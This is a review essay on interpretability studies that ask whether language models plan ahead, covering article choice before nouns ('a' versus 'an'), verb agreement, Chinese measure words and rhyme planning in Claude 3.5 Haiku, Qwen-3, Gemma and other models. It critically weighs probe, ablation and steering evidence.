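Dong and colleagues (2025) had language models write stories and trained probes to predict features of the whole response from the hidden states of the prompt. According to Hanna and Ameisen, Dong and colleagues treated successful prediction as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen repeated one of these experiments and added an intervention. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. They kept the stories with the four most common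 animals, usually 600 or more stories, and trained a small neural network to predict the animal from the last hidden state of the prompt. On Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta, the network scored between 0.6 and 0.7 on a measure that combines missed and false identifications, where 1 is perfect. It scored near 0.6 on the Qwen-3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters and below 0.5 on the other Qwen-3 models.

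Then they paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal and patched in the other prompt's hidden states at the last position in every layer. Every model they tested switched to the other prompt's animal less than 10% of the time. In most cases the animal didn't change.

This is good evidence that the last position did not control the choice of animal, even though a probe could predict the animal from it. The choice may still have depended on information elsewhere. The story's first sentence was still in the prompt, and the model could still attend to its hidden states. If several positions already encoded the choice of a fox, changing one of them might have had little effect. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge this, and note that the intervention worked somewhat better on Llama-3 8B.

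They have a second reason to doubt that the models were planning. One continuation reads "a small, curious fox darted into the garage", and "small" and "curious" suit many animals. Even if an intervention had turned the fox into a rabbit, the words before it would not have needed to change, so the experiment could have shown at most forward planning.

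## Do models choose the article by anticipating the noun?

An article has to fit the word after it, unlike an adjective such as "small" before "fox", so an experimenter can alter a model's representation of the coming noun and check whether the article changes too. Three studies have tried something like this. Hanna and Ameisen altered features for one noun at a time, Kim and Lee altered a feature for the first sound of the next word, and Maar and colleagues pushed models from one answer to a question toward another. The article changed in all three studies, though possibly for different reasons.

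### When models begin to write "an"

Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models their 458 descriptions of professions and objects and recorded the most probable next token. Each prompt began with a completed example, such as "Someone who provides treatment for physical or mental conditions is a therapist", because without one the models often continued with something other than an article.

All the models got "a" right more than 80% of the time. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, never chose "an". Accuracy on "an" rose with model size and passed 80% at 14 billion parameters. When the researchers supplied the correct article, the small models produced the intended noun fairly often, so finding the noun wasn't their only difficulty.

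The arithmetic prompts, where the model must continue "Now, there" with "is" or "are", gave a similar pattern. The two smallest models failed whenever the answer was 1, the 4-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than chance, and models with 8 billion or more parameters made no mistakes. Training also affected performance. Versions without instruction tuning (later training to follow requests) did slightly better on "an" and much worse on "is". Hanna and Ameisen attribute this to the training data, since the descriptions resemble ordinary text while arithmetic is a focus of instruction tuning.

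They also suggest why the ability appears so late. In ordinary training, a model predicts each word of text that people wrote. Even if it gives "an" a very low probability, the next step still uses the correct "an" from the text. The model never has to continue from its own wrong article, so preparing for the noun helps it less.

### Removing and strengthening "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen traced how the 14-billion-parameter model produces "an" by identifying the features that raised the word's probability and the earlier features that activated those. In the accountant prompt, the description activates features related to accounting. These activate features that promote the word "accountant", which in turn activate features that promote "an". The accounting features seem to represent the word "accountant" in general, and they respond to it even in text where the model isn't preparing to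 write it.

To find such features in every prompt, they counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at the last word of the prompt and either promoted the intended noun (or its first token) or had that noun in five of the ten texts that activated it most. They set these features to zero where a model had chosen the right article and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one.

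Setting the features to zero made "an" less likely, and strengthening them made it much more likely. This also happened in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, although those models often chose the wrong article without intervention. Removing randomly chosen features occasionally did some harm, but strengthening those random features didn't help, so a general disturbance can't explain the result.

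Neither intervention had much effect where the right article was "a". The noun may still contribute in those cases, but its effect would be hard to see if the model already favors "a". Suppose (with invented numbers) that a model gives "an" a probability of 12% without any help from the noun, and that noun features then shift the log-odds by 3 toward whichever article fits. For "accountant", the probability of "an" rises from 12% to 73%, so removing the features changes the model's choice. For "bookkeeper", the probability of "a" rises from 88% to 99%, so removing the features lowers it back to 88% and the model still writes "a".

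In a second measurement, the researchers calculated what share of the influence on the output passed through the planning features. For "an", the share was larger when the model was right than when it was wrong. For "a", it was slightly smaller when the model was right, although about as many planning features were active. "A" therefore seems to be mostly a default that the noun sometimes overrides.

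Even for "an" the share was modest. Hanna and Ameisen expected this, because much of the computation at that point establishes that an article is due and raises "a" and "an" together. A model could also reach the right article without using the noun. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied neurons that each promote one next token in GPT-2 and Pythia, two older families of models. They found attention heads that activate such a neuron only in certain contexts. One head helped promote "as" in phrases like "as early as", but not in "such as". Earlier work had already identified a neuron specialized for "an". If a head responded to descriptions of accountants by activating that neuron directly, the model could write "an" without representing "accountant". The ablations show that this can't be the whole explanation for Qwen-3, but it could still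 be part of it.

### Does the noun act on the article directly?

An active feature adds a vector to the hidden state, and this vector may raise the probability of several tokens at once. The vector for "accountant" might also happen to raise the probability of "an" slightly. Together with a general tendency to write some article, that would be enough to produce "an accountant", even if the model had no separate step that fits the article to the noun.

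Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features while holding all other features at their original values. The planning features could then affect the output directly, but not by activating features that promote "an". The effects became much weaker. Removing the planning features did less harm, and strengthening them made the right article less likely about as often as more likely. Most of their influence therefore passes through other features. Either route would satisfy Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning, since in both the representation of the noun changes the article, but the indirect route is harder to dismiss as an accident.

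The researchers scored the interventions by the probability of the correct article, so the results show that the noun features affect "an", but not that the same features go on to produce "accountant". The evidence that they produce the noun comes from a separate test, in which the models continued fragments of children's stories while the researchers strengthened the planning features. The models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" in front of it. Hanna and Ameisen take the missing articles as another sign that the noun features don't promote articles directly. The result also suggests that the features influence the choice between "a" and "an" only where the model is about to write an article anyway.

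The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters seem to fail because they often don't activate the noun features strongly enough. In these models, many planning features were active when they correctly wrote "an" and noticeably fewer when they wrote "a" by mistake. The smallest models had few in either case, and the 14-billion model had many in both. So when the 14-billion model writes "a" by mistake, the error probably happens in a later step.

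### Verbs, Spanish articles and Chinese measure words

In the arithmetic prompts, features for the number 1 had the same role as the "accountant" features. Removing them made "is" less likely and strengthening them made it more likely, while the probability of "are" hardly changed. Features for larger numbers were less common. The models may have no special representation for a number such as 7, or the transcoders may have missed it.

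The method largely failed in Spanish. The prompts described 411 objects, such as "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es", which calls for "el pulpo" (the octopus). No model got the feminine article "la" right more than 60% of the time. The few planning features found responded to the English word for the object, which has no grammatical gender, and changing them had very little effect. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that Qwen-3 isn't good enough at Spanish, so the result is weak evidence about how a model fluent in the language would choose between "el" and "la".

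The results were more interesting in Chinese, which these models handle well. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, a little like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread", and different nouns take different measure words. The researchers wrote ten sentences that led up to a measure word. In each, they weakened the features for the coming noun, such as "bird", and strengthened those for another sentence's noun, such as "painting". The smallest model switched to the other noun's measure word in about 20% of cases, and the model that switched most often did so in 52%.

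This test is more specific than removing "accountant", because the new noun predicts a particular new measure word. With "accountant" removed, the model can produce "a" simply because "a" is common. But the test used only ten sentences, and about half of the effect remained when the researchers blocked the indirect routes. Some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns, so the noun features may promote them directly.

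### A direction for the first sound

Kim and Lee began with the next word's sound instead of its identity. They used three models with one to three billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. From Wikipedia, they collected roughly 9,000 to 10,000 tokens that follow "a" or "an". They labeled a token as vowel-initial if at least 95% of its occurrences came after "an", and as consonant-initial if at least 95% came after "a".

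A classifier might separate the two groups by spelling alone, so the researchers trained one on words whose spelling and sound agree, such as "apple" and "banana", and tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university". It was right on 129 of the 132 exceptions across the three models. The classifier measures how far each word's embedding extends along a single direction, $d$. After the researchers removed $d$ from the embeddings, neither a new linear classifier nor a small neural network did better than chance. Their tests with invented words that varied only along $d$ had shown that models use this direction when the prompt already contains the noun.

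For ordinary text, they adapted the Future Lens method to look two tokens ahead. Take the hidden state $h$ at the word before an article. A linear map

$$F_\ell(h) = W_\ell h + b_\ell$$

turns the state at layer $\ell$ into an estimate of the final hidden state one position later, where the model has read the article and is about to write the next word. The researchers fitted the map on 90,000 examples and tested it on 10,000 others. They required $W_\ell$ to be orthogonal, which means that it can rotate or reflect a vector but not stretch it. This leaves the map less room to work out the answer for itself.

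In late layers, the next word was among the map's five most probable words about 90% of the time. The figure was much lower when the middle token was a random word instead of an article. In Llama 3.3 70B, for example, it was 82% for articles and 45% for random words.

The last step was to change the article. Because $W_\ell$ is orthogonal, its transpose undoes it, so Kim and Lee could carry the sound direction back to the position before the article:

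$$s_\ell = \frac{W_\ell^\top d}{\lVert W_\ell^\top d \rVert}.$$

They measured the average component of the hidden states along $s_\ell$ before "a" and before "an". Then, in 1,000 new examples of each article, they replaced this component with the other article's average. At the most effective layers, this flipped 84% to 90% of the articles. In the 70-billion-parameter model, 86% flipped. In French, where "le" and "la" become "l'" before a vowel sound, 75% flipped, and in Italian, which alternates between "un" and "uno", 66% did.

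These rates are higher than we would expect in ordinary text, because Kim and Lee kept an example only if the model's top prediction was the actual article and its top prediction after that article was the actual next word. This filter makes sense for studying how models make correct choices. But it excludes every case where the model chose the wrong article or expected a different word after it, and in those cases the article the model chose might not match the word it anticipated.

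The researchers applied the same filter to the random words, so the filter alone doesn't explain why articles did better. Some of the gap may come from how much the middle word helps predict the next one. In one control example, the map has to predict "particles" without the word before it, "atomic", which is hard. An article adds so little meaning that the word after it depends mostly on what came earlier.

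### What the sound feature leaves open

If changing a model's sound feature turns "an" into "a", that shows the feature affects the article, but not that the model had already represented a particular noun. The probability of "an" is a sum over all the words that could follow it, and such a feature would be a convenient way to compute that sum.

Suppose, as a simplification, that the model's forecast is an average of the vectors for all the candidate words, weighted by their probabilities. Let $v(w)$ be a word's value along the sound direction, which is 1 for words that begin with a vowel sound and -1 for the rest. Then the forecast's value along that direction is

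$$\sum_w P(w)\,v(w) = P(\text{an}) - P(\text{a}).$$

Suppose the probabilities are 0.40 for "accountant", 0.35 for "bookkeeper" and 0.25 for "clerk". Subtracting the total for nouns that take "a" from the total for nouns that take "an" gives 0.40 - 0.60 = -0.20. The model can use this value to choose the article without settling on a noun. An experimenter who raises the value to 1 will turn "a" into "an" as reliably as if there had been only one candidate noun. The finding that the next word is usually among the top five is consistent with the model either choosing one noun or weighing several. Kim and Lee counted only how often the article flipped, so their experiment doesn't test whether the noun would have changed too.

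Another concern is that steering flipped many articles only in the last few layers, even though the forecast was already accurate in earlier ones. In those last layers, the hidden state is about to determine the article's probability, so a direction that separates "a" from "an" might change that probability almost directly. Steering experiments on couplets raise a similar worry, since *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) found that the most effective position responded to any added direction. It would help to know how closely $s_\ell$ matches the difference between the output vectors for "a" and "an".

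The direction $d$ may not represent sound, either. The labels came from the use of "a" and "an" in Wikipedia, so $d$ might only mean "goes with 'an'". When the researchers asked the models directly whether an invented noun began with a vowel sound, moving the noun along $d$ had only a weak and inconsistent effect on the answer. They conclude that models use different information to choose articles than to answer questions about pronunciation. That is plausible, and either description of $d$ works equally well for choosing an article. Kim and Lee call their account of the mechanism limited because they inferred it through a fitted map and did not identify the computations inside the model.

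### Steering an answer from "an eye" to "a heart"

Maar and colleagues asked language models questions that hinted at a noun without mentioning it. They used 20 nouns in ten pairs, such as "eye" and "heart" or "elephant" and "whale", where one noun takes "an" and the other "a". Every prompt began with two other questions and their answers, "a bicycle" and "an airplane".

To steer from "eye" to "heart", they built a vector from 13 questions about each noun, as they had for rhymes. They added it at one position and one layer while the model read a new question about eyes. Steering worked best at the last word of the question or at the question mark, depending on the model and the type of question. The reported results come from the best combination of layer and position for each model, so they may somewhat overstate the effect of steering.

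Steering made the new noun more common and shifted the articles in the expected direction in all 23 models, which ranged from 1 to 32 billion parameters. On questions that strongly suggested the original noun, the new noun appeared much less often than in answers to its own questions. Maar and colleagues think this is because the model's representation of the expected answer is spread over several positions and layers. Steering worked better on neutral questions that either noun in the pair could answer, such as "What large mammal is endangered?"

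Differences between the tests may explain why steering changed the articles of a 1-billion-parameter model, while Qwen-3 with 1.7 billion parameters never wrote "an" unprompted. Maar and colleagues kept only questions that at least two of three small models had answered correctly, and first showed the models an answer with "an". They also measured how often each article appeared, whereas Hanna and Ameisen recorded only the most probable one, which can hide a rise in the probability of "an".

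The harder problem is that the two nouns in each pair take different articles, so questions about eyes and questions about hearts lead to different articles as well as different nouns. The steering vector contains whatever distinguishes the two sets of questions, so it could include a separate push toward "a". Steering would then change both the noun and the article, but the noun wouldn't be the reason for the article.

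A smaller experiment by Maar and colleagues shows that such a separation is possible. They gave Gemma3 27B questions like "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" and began the answer with "Now there". Half the questions had the answer 1 and half had 3. When the researchers used a vector to steer the model toward 3 on questions with the answer 1, the verb changed to "are" 53% of the time, but the number never became 3.

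The opposite direction gave better evidence of planning. Steering from 3 toward 1 changed the verb and the number in only about 9% of cases each, but for the question about the keys the model wrote "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. To test whether the vector had changed only the verb and the model had then fitted the number to it, the researchers supplied the word "is" without steering. The model never wrote "1", so the vector must have carried something about the number itself, at least for a few questions. It would be useful to check the nouns in a similar way, by giving the model a question about eyes, supplying "a", and counting how often it answers "heart".

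### Is "an accountant" a single unit?

Models often write a long word as several tokens, and few people would call it planning when the first token fits the rest. Perhaps a model stores "an accountant" the same way, with "an" as its first piece. Hanna and Ameisen reply that their models also prepare for the number in "there is 1 dog left", a phrase much less likely to be stored as a unit.

The reply helps, but "is 1" is also a short and common sequence. Their other results answer the objection better. Models sometimes wrote the intended noun even after the wrong article, whether the noun takes "a" or "an". A model that could produce "accountant" only as the second half of "an accountant" would not write "a accountant". If "an" were just the first half of that unit, we also wouldn't expect the effect to shrink so much when the researchers held constant the features that promote "an".

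### One noun or several candidates?

Showing that a model anticipates only one noun is harder. Hanna and Ameisen looked for features of the noun they expected. Finding that "accountant" is active doesn't rule out that "bookkeeper" is active too, and multiplying the features of "accountant" by five makes it dominate any other candidates. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that models keep information about correct continuations they don't write, so several nouns could well be active at once.

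A more informative experiment would remove the features for a competing noun, such as "bookkeeper". If the probability of "an" then rose, both nouns had been influencing the model's choice of article. If it didn't change, "accountant" was probably already the only strong candidate.

This objection counts against the claim that the model has chosen "accountant" before it writes "an", but not against planning as Hanna and Ameisen define it, because a representation of "accountant" can raise the probability of both "an" and "accountant" while representations of other nouns lower it.

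### How far each study gets

Of the three, Hanna and Ameisen give the best evidence for the fourth and strongest claim about planning, that information about the later word shapes the words before it. When they changed features for a specific noun, the article changed. Their evidence that these features also cause the noun is less direct, and Maar and colleagues have stronger evidence on that point. Kim and Lee show that models use information about the next word's first sound, but not that they use a representation of the word itself.

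| Claim | Hanna and Ameisen | Kim and Lee | Maar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The output is sensitive to the later word | Yes, but the smallest models never write "an" | Assumed, since they kept only correct predictions | Yes, on easy questions |
| 2. A hidden state contains information about it | Yes, features for the noun | Yes, the next word is usually in the top five | Implied by the success of steering |
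| 3. That information causes the later word | Partly, from a separate test in stories | Not tested | Yes, though steering often fails to change the noun |
| 4. It also shapes the word before | Yes for "an" and "is", hardly for "a" and "are" | Yes for the first sound, not shown for a particular noun | The article shifts, but perhaps independently of the noun |

There is therefore good evidence that the larger Qwen-3 models anticipate the noun when they choose "an", though they could do this without settling on one noun. A model may need to anticipate very little to choose "a", because "a" is the right article most of the time.

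## How was rhyme planning shown in Claude 3.5 Haiku?

The choice between "a" and "an" can reveal preparation only for the next word. A rhyme allows for a longer plan, because a poet who chooses the rhyme before starting a line can shape every word that leads to it. Lindsey and colleagues studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Their experiments suggest that "rabbit" was influencing the line before the model had written "His".

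### What the finished couplet leaves open

The second line seems to lead up to its last word, "rabbit." "Like a" sets up a comparison, "starving" suggests an animal, and rabbits eat carrots. A poet who chose "rabbit" first could have written the same line.

A model that never looked ahead could also have written this couplet. "His hunger was like a starving" is an ordinary start to a comparison, which "wolf" or "dog" would finish well. When the model reaches the last word, it can still look back at the first line and choose "rabbit", which fits the carrot and rhymes with "grab it". Without planning, it would need some luck, because few words rhyme with "grab it" and many phrases would leave no place for one. Luck would be a poor explanation if a model rhymed well over thousands of couplets, but that model might still have learned to avoid phrases that are hard to finish with a rhyme, without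 choosing a particular word in advance.

Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to improvise its rhymes, and Anthropic says they set out to show that it didn't plan. They thought they would find two parallel paths, one favoring words that made sense and the other words that rhymed, which would meet at the end of the line. The finding that the model plans is slightly more credible because they were looking for the opposite, though they had not preregistered the study.

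### Tracing "rabbit" back to the line break

To find out where "rabbit" came from, the researchers used an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that contributed to one output token on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build one. The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the hidden state at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.

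The researchers then replace the model's MLP layers with the transcoder. They copy the attention patterns from the original run and add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP layers' output. For that one prompt, the substitute model produces exactly the same output as Claude.

With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and its connection to feature $t$ has weight $w_{s \to t}$, the total input to $t$ is

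$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\,w_{s \to t}.$$

Suppose (with invented numbers) that a feature promoting "rabbit" receives 5 from a feature at the line break, 2 from one at "starving" and -1 from all the others. Its total input is 6, mostly from the line break. The researchers trace such contributions backward from the output token and discard the minor ones. Discarding them typically removes about nine tenths of the features and other nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behavior. The researchers then group features with similar roles by hand.

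Important parts of the graph for "rabbit" were at the line break, before the second line began. Features at "it", the last word of the first line, activated features for words with a similar ending. Those features activated others for "rabbit" and "habit", which then contributed to features at the end of the second line that make the model write "rabbit". If the model had improvised, the graph should have shown rhyme and meaning coming together at the last word.

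Finding "rabbit" at the line break establishes planning only if the model uses it. In the graph, these features contribute to the output, but the graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues then changed the features in Claude itself.

### Changing the planned word

The researchers first found that changes at the line break strongly affected the probability of the last word. They then had the model write the whole second line again, drawing 500 samples for each experiment.

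When researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "a powerful habit". The adjective "powerful" suits the new ending, which is better evidence of planning than the change of rhyme. A model that chose its rhyme only at the end of the line might also have switched to "habit", but it would already have written "like a starving", and "a starving habit" makes little sense.

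Researchers also suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green" found in a different poem. The model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and did not rhyme. A search for a rhyme at the end of the line would not have produced that word. Strengthening the feature might make a model mention green anywhere in the line, so the word's position at the end suggests that the model treats a word represented at the line break as the word the line should end with.

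The same intervention had no effect at any other position they tried. This is a useful control, because a general disturbance should have had some effect at other positions too. It may be less informative about where a plan could be stored. Ameisen and colleagues keep attention patterns fixed during their interventions. If the couplet test did the same, the end of the line kept attending to the same positions as before, and a "green" feature placed elsewhere would have had little chance of reaching it.

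Lindsey and colleagues often found important information at line breaks and punctuation marks outside poetry too, including features for harmful requests at the line breaks after a user's message. The model may use such tokens as a convenient place to store information for generating later text.

### Did "rabbit" shape the words before it?

To test for backward planning, Lindsey and colleagues made a second attribution graph for "like", the fourth word of the line. The same "rabbit" features at the line break contributed to that word. They promoted features that are active before phrases such as "like a", which would lead toward a comparison with an animal. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed this part of the line to wording that suited "habit".

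This is stronger evidence than the article experiments gave, because "like" comes three words before "rabbit" and nothing in English grammar links the two.

Lindsey and colleagues also emphasize that two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit," were active at once. In their view, the model was considering alternatives rather than just predicting its own output, since pushing it toward either word changed what it wrote. "Considering" may be too strong a word if it implies a comparison. The experiments show that the model represented both words and could write "habit" when "rabbit" was suppressed. A model that activates every suitable rhyme in proportion to how well it fits would behave the same way, and it would still be planning by Hanna and Ameisen's definition.

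### Twenty-five more poems

One couplet might not be representative, so Lindsey and colleagues added "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. If they tried both words in every poem, that is about 35 successes out of 50.

The published successful lines vary in how well they prepare for the ending. After a first line about moonlight, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", where the meadow makes the color natural. After a line about boxes of books, it wrote about stories that make pages "hop and bounce like a rabbit". But a limerick about a bot named Claude continued with "who tried to be helpful and green", where the last word seems tacked on. One of the "rabbit" lines ends in "a timid hare", so the feature may represent the animal more than the word.

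The 70% measures how often an experimenter can impose an ending on the model, not how often the model chooses one in advance by itself. A model could reliably follow imposed endings and still usually not plan its own. Suppression is more informative about the model's own planning because it removes something the model was already using, but the detailed suppression results come from the carrot couplet.

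In a footnote, Lindsey and colleagues report finding features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, which is the nearest thing to a rate of unprompted planning. They say the transcoder may lack features for some of the planned words, or the model may not always plan.

The first reason is quite plausible. The largest transcoder for Haiku has a reconstruction error of 21.7%, so it misses a good deal of the model's activity. Its features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them. A plan to write a particular word could be spread over several such features, which would make it hard to recognize. But the study doesn't rule out the second reason. Researchers could try to distinguish the two by copying the entire hidden state at the line break from one poem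 into another, as Ma and Rui do in open models, since this doesn't require a feature for each word.

Anthropic's public summary goes further, saying that Claude "will plan what it will say many words ahead". "Can plan" would be closer to the evidence. Lindsey and colleagues are more careful in the paper, where they call their case studies existence proofs, meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in some contexts. They also describe the selection as "undoubtedly a biased sample" shaped by what their tools can detect.

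### How much depends on the substitute model?

The error terms guarantee that the substitute model gives the same output as Claude on the chosen prompt, but not that it computes that output in the same way. A cross-layer transcoder can omit steps by design, because its features can skip layers. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, an ordinary transcoder shows a chain of seven features for Copenhagen, each activating the next. The cross-layer version collapses this chain into the first layer. The resulting graph is easier to read but may leave out part of what the model does.

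Ameisen and colleagues checked how well the substitute predicts the effects of interventions. One layer after a change, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences then grew with each layer. The graphs also don't show why the model attends to one position rather than another. In the carrot couplet, a graph can show that information from the line break reached the last word, but not why the model attended to the line break to find a rhyme.

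These weaknesses affect some claims more than others. The claim that Claude gets from "it" to "rabbit" and "habit" through similar-sounding endings depends heavily on the substitute model. The finding that changing Claude's activity at the line break changes the rhyme does not, because the researchers made the change in Claude itself and read the result from its output. For this reason, they consider effects on the output their most important validation. They labeled and grouped the features before measuring any effects.

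It is fairly well established that the "rabbit" features contribute to the model's choice of rhyme, but the size of their contribution is uncertain because the interventions are fairly imprecise. The researchers usually changed several features at once and reported the layer where the effect was largest. They also suppressed features by setting their values below zero, which may steer the model away from "rabbit" as well as cancel a plan to write it. Setting a feature to exactly zero might do too little, since the transcoder captures only part of the representation.

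### The same couplet in a newer Claude

Later work at Anthropic tested the couplet without a transcoder. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of language models in which the first describes a hidden state in English and the second tries to reconstruct the hidden state from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

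Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used a language model to describe in words the activations of Claude Opus 4.6, a larger and more recent model than Claude 3.5 Haiku. At the line break after "grab it", the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit as the likely ending. This is weak evidence of planning by itself, because the describing model could guess "rabbit" from knowing that the poem mentions a carrot and "grab it". Its early training even encouraged such guesses, because it learned from summaries of what a language model would need to predict the next words. The describing model also makes things up. The paper points out that the description included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt.

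Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They reconstructed a hidden state from each version and took the difference, $\Delta$. They then added it to the real hidden state $h$ at the line break, with a strength $\alpha$ relative to the size of $h$:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}.$$

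At steering strengths of 0.5 and above, no line ended in "rabbit", and the most common endings became "mouse" and "house", as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But the steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were incoherent, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The words before the ending show little sign of backward planning, since "ferocious" suits a mouse no better than a rabbit.

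A more direct test replaced the whole hidden state at the line break with one reconstructed from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter most at a different layer, may be spread over several tokens, or may be lost in the reconstruction. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when made at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan. This supports the original finding for Haiku without relying on the transcoder, although the test came from the same company and used the same couplet.

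The couplet is also a poor choice for testing a newer model. Anthropic published it in March 2025, in a paper and a popular summary, so Opus 4.6 may well have been trained on it. Without steering, Opus 4.6 gave exactly the same second line as Haiku. If it had memorized the line, "rabbit" could be active at the line break from recall rather than planning. A new couplet with an equally restrictive rhyme would avoid this problem.

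Outside researchers can't check any of these results directly, because they have no access to Claude's hidden states. Anthropic has released its circuit-tracing tools for open models, including Gemma-2-2B and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. In a joint review with researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that other groups have reproduced many of the general findings, but that the mechanisms in small models are often less "exciting" than those in Haiku. The open questions they list include when models form plans and how rich those plans can be. Researchers looking for rhyme planning in open models have reached conflicting conclusions.

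## Why do studies of rhyme disagree about which models plan?

Four studies of open models reached four different conclusions about whether models plan their rhymes. Nainani and colleagues concluded that Gemma-2-2B improvises. Maar and colleagues found planning in all 23 models they tested, the smallest with 1 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 plans its rhymes forward but hardly backward. Ma and Rui tested 14 models and found only one, Gemma-3-27B, that uses rhyme information stored at the line break. Some of these models appear in more than one study, and most of the disagreement comes from how the researchers tested for planning.

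### Gemma-2-2B and the carrot couplet

Nainani and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B the same line about a carrot that Claude 3.5 Haiku had followed with a line ending in "rabbit". Gemma wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The rhyme works, but "crunchy" describes a carrot much better than a habit, so the line doesn't read as if the model had prepared for its last word.

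They used features from sparse autoencoders trained on the outputs of the model's MLP layers. For each word of the line, they collected enough features to recover at least 60% of the model's original prediction, then kept those that directly promote some later word of the line. They suppressed these features to see whether the next word, the words in between and the later word all changed.

No group of features passed this test. The features that promote "habit" affected the output only just before Gemma wrote the word. Its choice of "habit" also involved features for small units of sound and features for compulsion, which respond to phrases such as "had to grab". Gemma seems to have combined sound and theme at the end of the line, as Anthropic's researchers had expected Claude to do.

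Nainani and colleagues reasonably call improvisation a working hypothesis. Their test can only detect a plan for a specific word. It would miss a plan to end the line with something that sounds like "grab it" if that plan involved no feature that promotes "habit". The autoencoders came from the base version of the model and covered only the MLP layers, and the conclusion about rhyme is based on a single couplet.

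### Steering 23 models and regenerating the last word

Maar and colleagues worked on a much larger scale. They chose ten rhyme families, such as words in "-ight" and words in "-ake", and used 85 first lines per family to build steering vectors and 20 to test them. Each model wrote 50 second lines for every test line, or 1,000 couplets per family. They added the vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it.

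Steering at the last word changed the rhyme in every model. In most models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as correct rhymes did without steering. The clear exceptions were the base versions of Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhymed poorly even without steering. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

Maar and colleagues used a regeneration test to find out whether the earlier words in a line prepare for its rhyme. For example, after a first line ending in "brick", a model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The researchers then removed the first line and the word "trick", and had the same model finish "And stood for years, enduring every". The input no longer contains "brick", so if the model still tends to choose words in "-ick", the remaining words of the line must make that rhyme more likely. The researchers used the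 average frequency of the other rhyme families as the chance level, and all 23 models exceeded it.

Researchers repeated the test on lines the models wrote under steering. These lines favored the new rhyme about as strongly as ordinary lines favored the original one. So steering had also changed the earlier words in a way that suited the new ending.

The subject of the poem could explain part of this result. A line that follows one ending in "night" will often be about the night. A model might write "The stars above were shining", and "bright" would finish that line well even if rhyme had no influence on the model. The chance level doesn't correct for this, because most of the other rhyme families have no connection with the night. Steering only partly rules it out, because a vector built from lines ending in "night" and "light" may encode their subject as well as their sound. A fairer baseline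 would be the second lines that the model writes after the same first lines when it isn't asked to rhyme.

The preparation also seems to start late. In Gemma2 9B, the researchers found two attention heads (units that each move one kind of information between positions) that carry much of the rhyme information. In four couplets, giving just these two heads the outputs they have under steering reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect at the point where the steered and unsteered lines diverged. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they usually affect the choice of words only near the second line's end. In the couplet about the brick house, the two versions diverge after "enduring", where the unsteered model continues with "every trick" and the steered one with "sun and rain", so the preparation covers two or three words rather than a whole line.

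### Qwen-3 looks back near the end of the line

Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 models complete 985 first lines on 43 topics. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels count as a rhyme, as in "craze" and "page".

They traced which features led to the rhyming word in up to 100 successful couplets per model, such as "Fury burns where calm once stayed, / Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The larger models show little sign of a plan when they begin the second line. Later in the line, features that signal that the line is about to end become active. These make the model attend to the end of the first line and bring over features for the sound "-ayed", which eventually lead to "laid".

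Interventions supported this account. When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened the features that represent the approaching end of a line, most models rhymed more than two words early and sometimes kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Weakening the same features cut the rhyming rate to below 20% in all but the smallest model, even though the researchers had chosen couplets the models could rhyme.

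Hanna and Ameisen then tested for planning at the end of the first line by suppressing the features for the original rhyme and strengthening those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters wrote the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which the researchers count as forward planning.

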